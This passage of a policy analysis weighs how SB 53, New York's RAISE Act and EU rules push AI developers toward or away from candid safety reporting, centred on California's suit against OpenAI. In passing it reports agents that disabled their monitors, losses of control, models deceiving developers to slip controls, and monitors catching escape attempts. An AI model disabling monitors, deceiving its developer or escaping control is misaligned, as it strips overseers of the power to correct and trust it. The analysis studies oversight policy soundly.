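SB 53's duties to report incidents have a gap. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI might therefore not have had to report any of the 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents under SB 53. This may help explain why Bonta had to rely on subpoenas to find out about them.

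The European Code is broader here. It gives developers five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if nobody is hurt. A break-in at another company would probably qualify.

### What a million-dollar fine adds

In the first example of the condition for honest reporting, a firm gains $100 million from a false claim. If the claim is exposed, the firm loses $500 million through lost trust and pays a $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. With a 20% chance of exposure, the expected cost of lying is $100.2 million, of which the fine accounts for only $200,000.

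The next table shows how likely exposure has to be before honesty is more profitable than dishonesty. The European fine is calculated for a firm with yearly revenue of $20 billion and a regulator willing to impose the maximum.

| Penalty for the false claim | Chance of exposure needed if lost trust costs $500 million | If the firm loses no trust |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (SB 53) | 20% | No chance is high enough |
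| $3 million (RAISE Act, later violation) | 20% | No chance is high enough |
| $1 million, and a court takes back the $100 million gain | 17% | 99% |
| $600 million (3% of revenue in the EU) | 9% | 17% |

The third row shows why taking away profits is a weak deterrent by itself. A firm that has to return its profit only if it is caught has little to lose from making a false safety claim.

Only the maximum European fine is large enough to deter the lie in practice without the added threat of reputational damage. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and the AI Office has had the power to fine these developers only since August. A European fine of $60 million, a tenth of the maximum, would also be too small to deter the lie on its own.

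Courts could make the American fines much larger by counting many violations. The maximum fine under SB 53 would be $80 million if a court counted each of 80 false statements as a separate violation. Developers can't know how a court will count when they decide what to publish. This uncertainty may deter a cautious company more than the maximum for a single violation suggests, but a company in a hurry may assume the lowest count.

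An injunction could have a greater effect than any of these fines. If a judge barred OpenAI from testing its most capable models until it had fixed its monitoring, each month of delay might cost the company far more than $1 million. The FDA's power over drug companies works the same way.

### Whether liability teaches firms to say less

A developer that studies California's complaint could conclude that being candid about risks increases its legal risk. Bonta's evidence includes OpenAI's decade of warnings about cyberattacks, its October report on agents that disabled their monitors, and a November research paper in which it found that more capable models are harder to supervise. The state uses these publications to argue that OpenAI knew enough to doubt its own reassurances, though it didn't sue OpenAI for publishing them.

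Suppose a developer tests its monitors and finds that they catch 90% of escape attempts. It could publish the figure, write that its monitoring is "robust", or leave the subject out. Publishing the figure is the most useful option for readers but the riskiest for the developer, because the state can sue if the true rate turns out to be 70%. "Robust" is harder to prove false, and if the developer leaves the subject out, there is no claim to disprove. A developer that wanted to avoid liability would therefore choose the option that tells readers the least.

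Supporters of mandatory disclosure reply that a legislature can require firms to publish. SB 53 does this for frameworks and for the reports that accompany new models. The attorney general can sue a developer for failing to publish as well as for publishing something false, so it can't avoid a lawsuit by never writing a framework.

But a company that must publish its own safety commitments can still write them vaguely, and it benefits from doing so. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for such a model and that OpenAI hadn't used them. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that this model didn't need the safeguards.

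A developer can also promise less. SB 53 requires it to publish its reasons for any major change to its framework, but doesn't prevent it from weakening the framework. The four developers that dropped or softened their pledges to pause left fewer promises that anyone could accuse them of breaking.

A law could limit vague safety claims by specifying the facts a company must publish, such as the share of planted escape attempts that its monitors caught and the conditions of the test. But legislators could pick the wrong number, and companies would then work to improve it, as New York's surgeons did by avoiding very sick patients.

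The law can also protect people who report promptly. In American aviation, courts can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which lets investigators write frankly about causes. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of the state's public records, so a developer can warn officials without immediately alerting its customers. The law could protect early reports more strongly, to encourage the candor that regulators need, while giving no protection to reassuring statements that turn out to be false.

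Little would be lost if developers stopped promising "constant oversight" because they couldn't prove it, since the phrase might have misled readers. It would be more harmful if they also stopped publishing failed tests, research on the weaknesses of their own monitors, and accounts of their accidents. Plaintiffs are most likely to use these publications in future lawsuits.

A little evidence suggests that legal pressure hasn't silenced OpenAI yet. It published the November paper on the difficulty of supervising models after California had subpoenaed the company, and it announced its agreements with four outside evaluators on the day California sued. But it may have decided to publish the paper long before the subpoena, and neither disclosure shows what its lawyers now remove from drafts.

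### What the first rulings and audits could reveal

OpenAI will probably ask the judge to dismiss at least part of the case before trial. A ruling on that request would show developers which of their statements carry legal risk. If the judge treats "robust monitoring" as puffery, companies can keep using the phrase with little risk, and readers will have good reason to ignore it. If the judge lets the claim go forward, every developer will have a reason to check whether its monitoring is as robust as it says.

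Discovery, the exchange of documents before trial, could reveal more than the verdict. Daniel Ho, who also took part in the reanalysis of the restaurant grades, told Myrow that this process might produce a fuller account of what happened. The most useful documents would be the complete, dated list of losses of control and the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke. They would show whether the people who wrote the public assurances had access to the same facts as the engineers. But OpenAI and the state might settle first, and the public could then get a promise of better safeguards without learning why the old ones failed. A settlement that required publication of the incident list would prevent this.

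The audits that developers promised in the White House Accord could test the same statements without a lawsuit. An auditor could pick 20 specific claims from a developer's latest system card and check whether the developer's records support each one. If the records supported 19 and the developer corrected the twentieth, readers could give the next card more credit. If the auditor wrote only that the developer's controls were "appropriate", readers would have another vague assurance to interpret.

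Researchers can measure the effect on candor by counting the specific claims, failed tests and admitted weaknesses in system cards from before and after the first important ruling. If only reassuring claims declined, that would suggest liability had improved the documents. If admitted weaknesses disappeared too, the EU's AI Office could check whether the same companies still described them in their confidential reports to Europe. Developers that disclosed weaknesses in those reports but omitted them from their American publications would be responding to legal risk, and American legislators would then have good reason to require them to publish those weaknesses.
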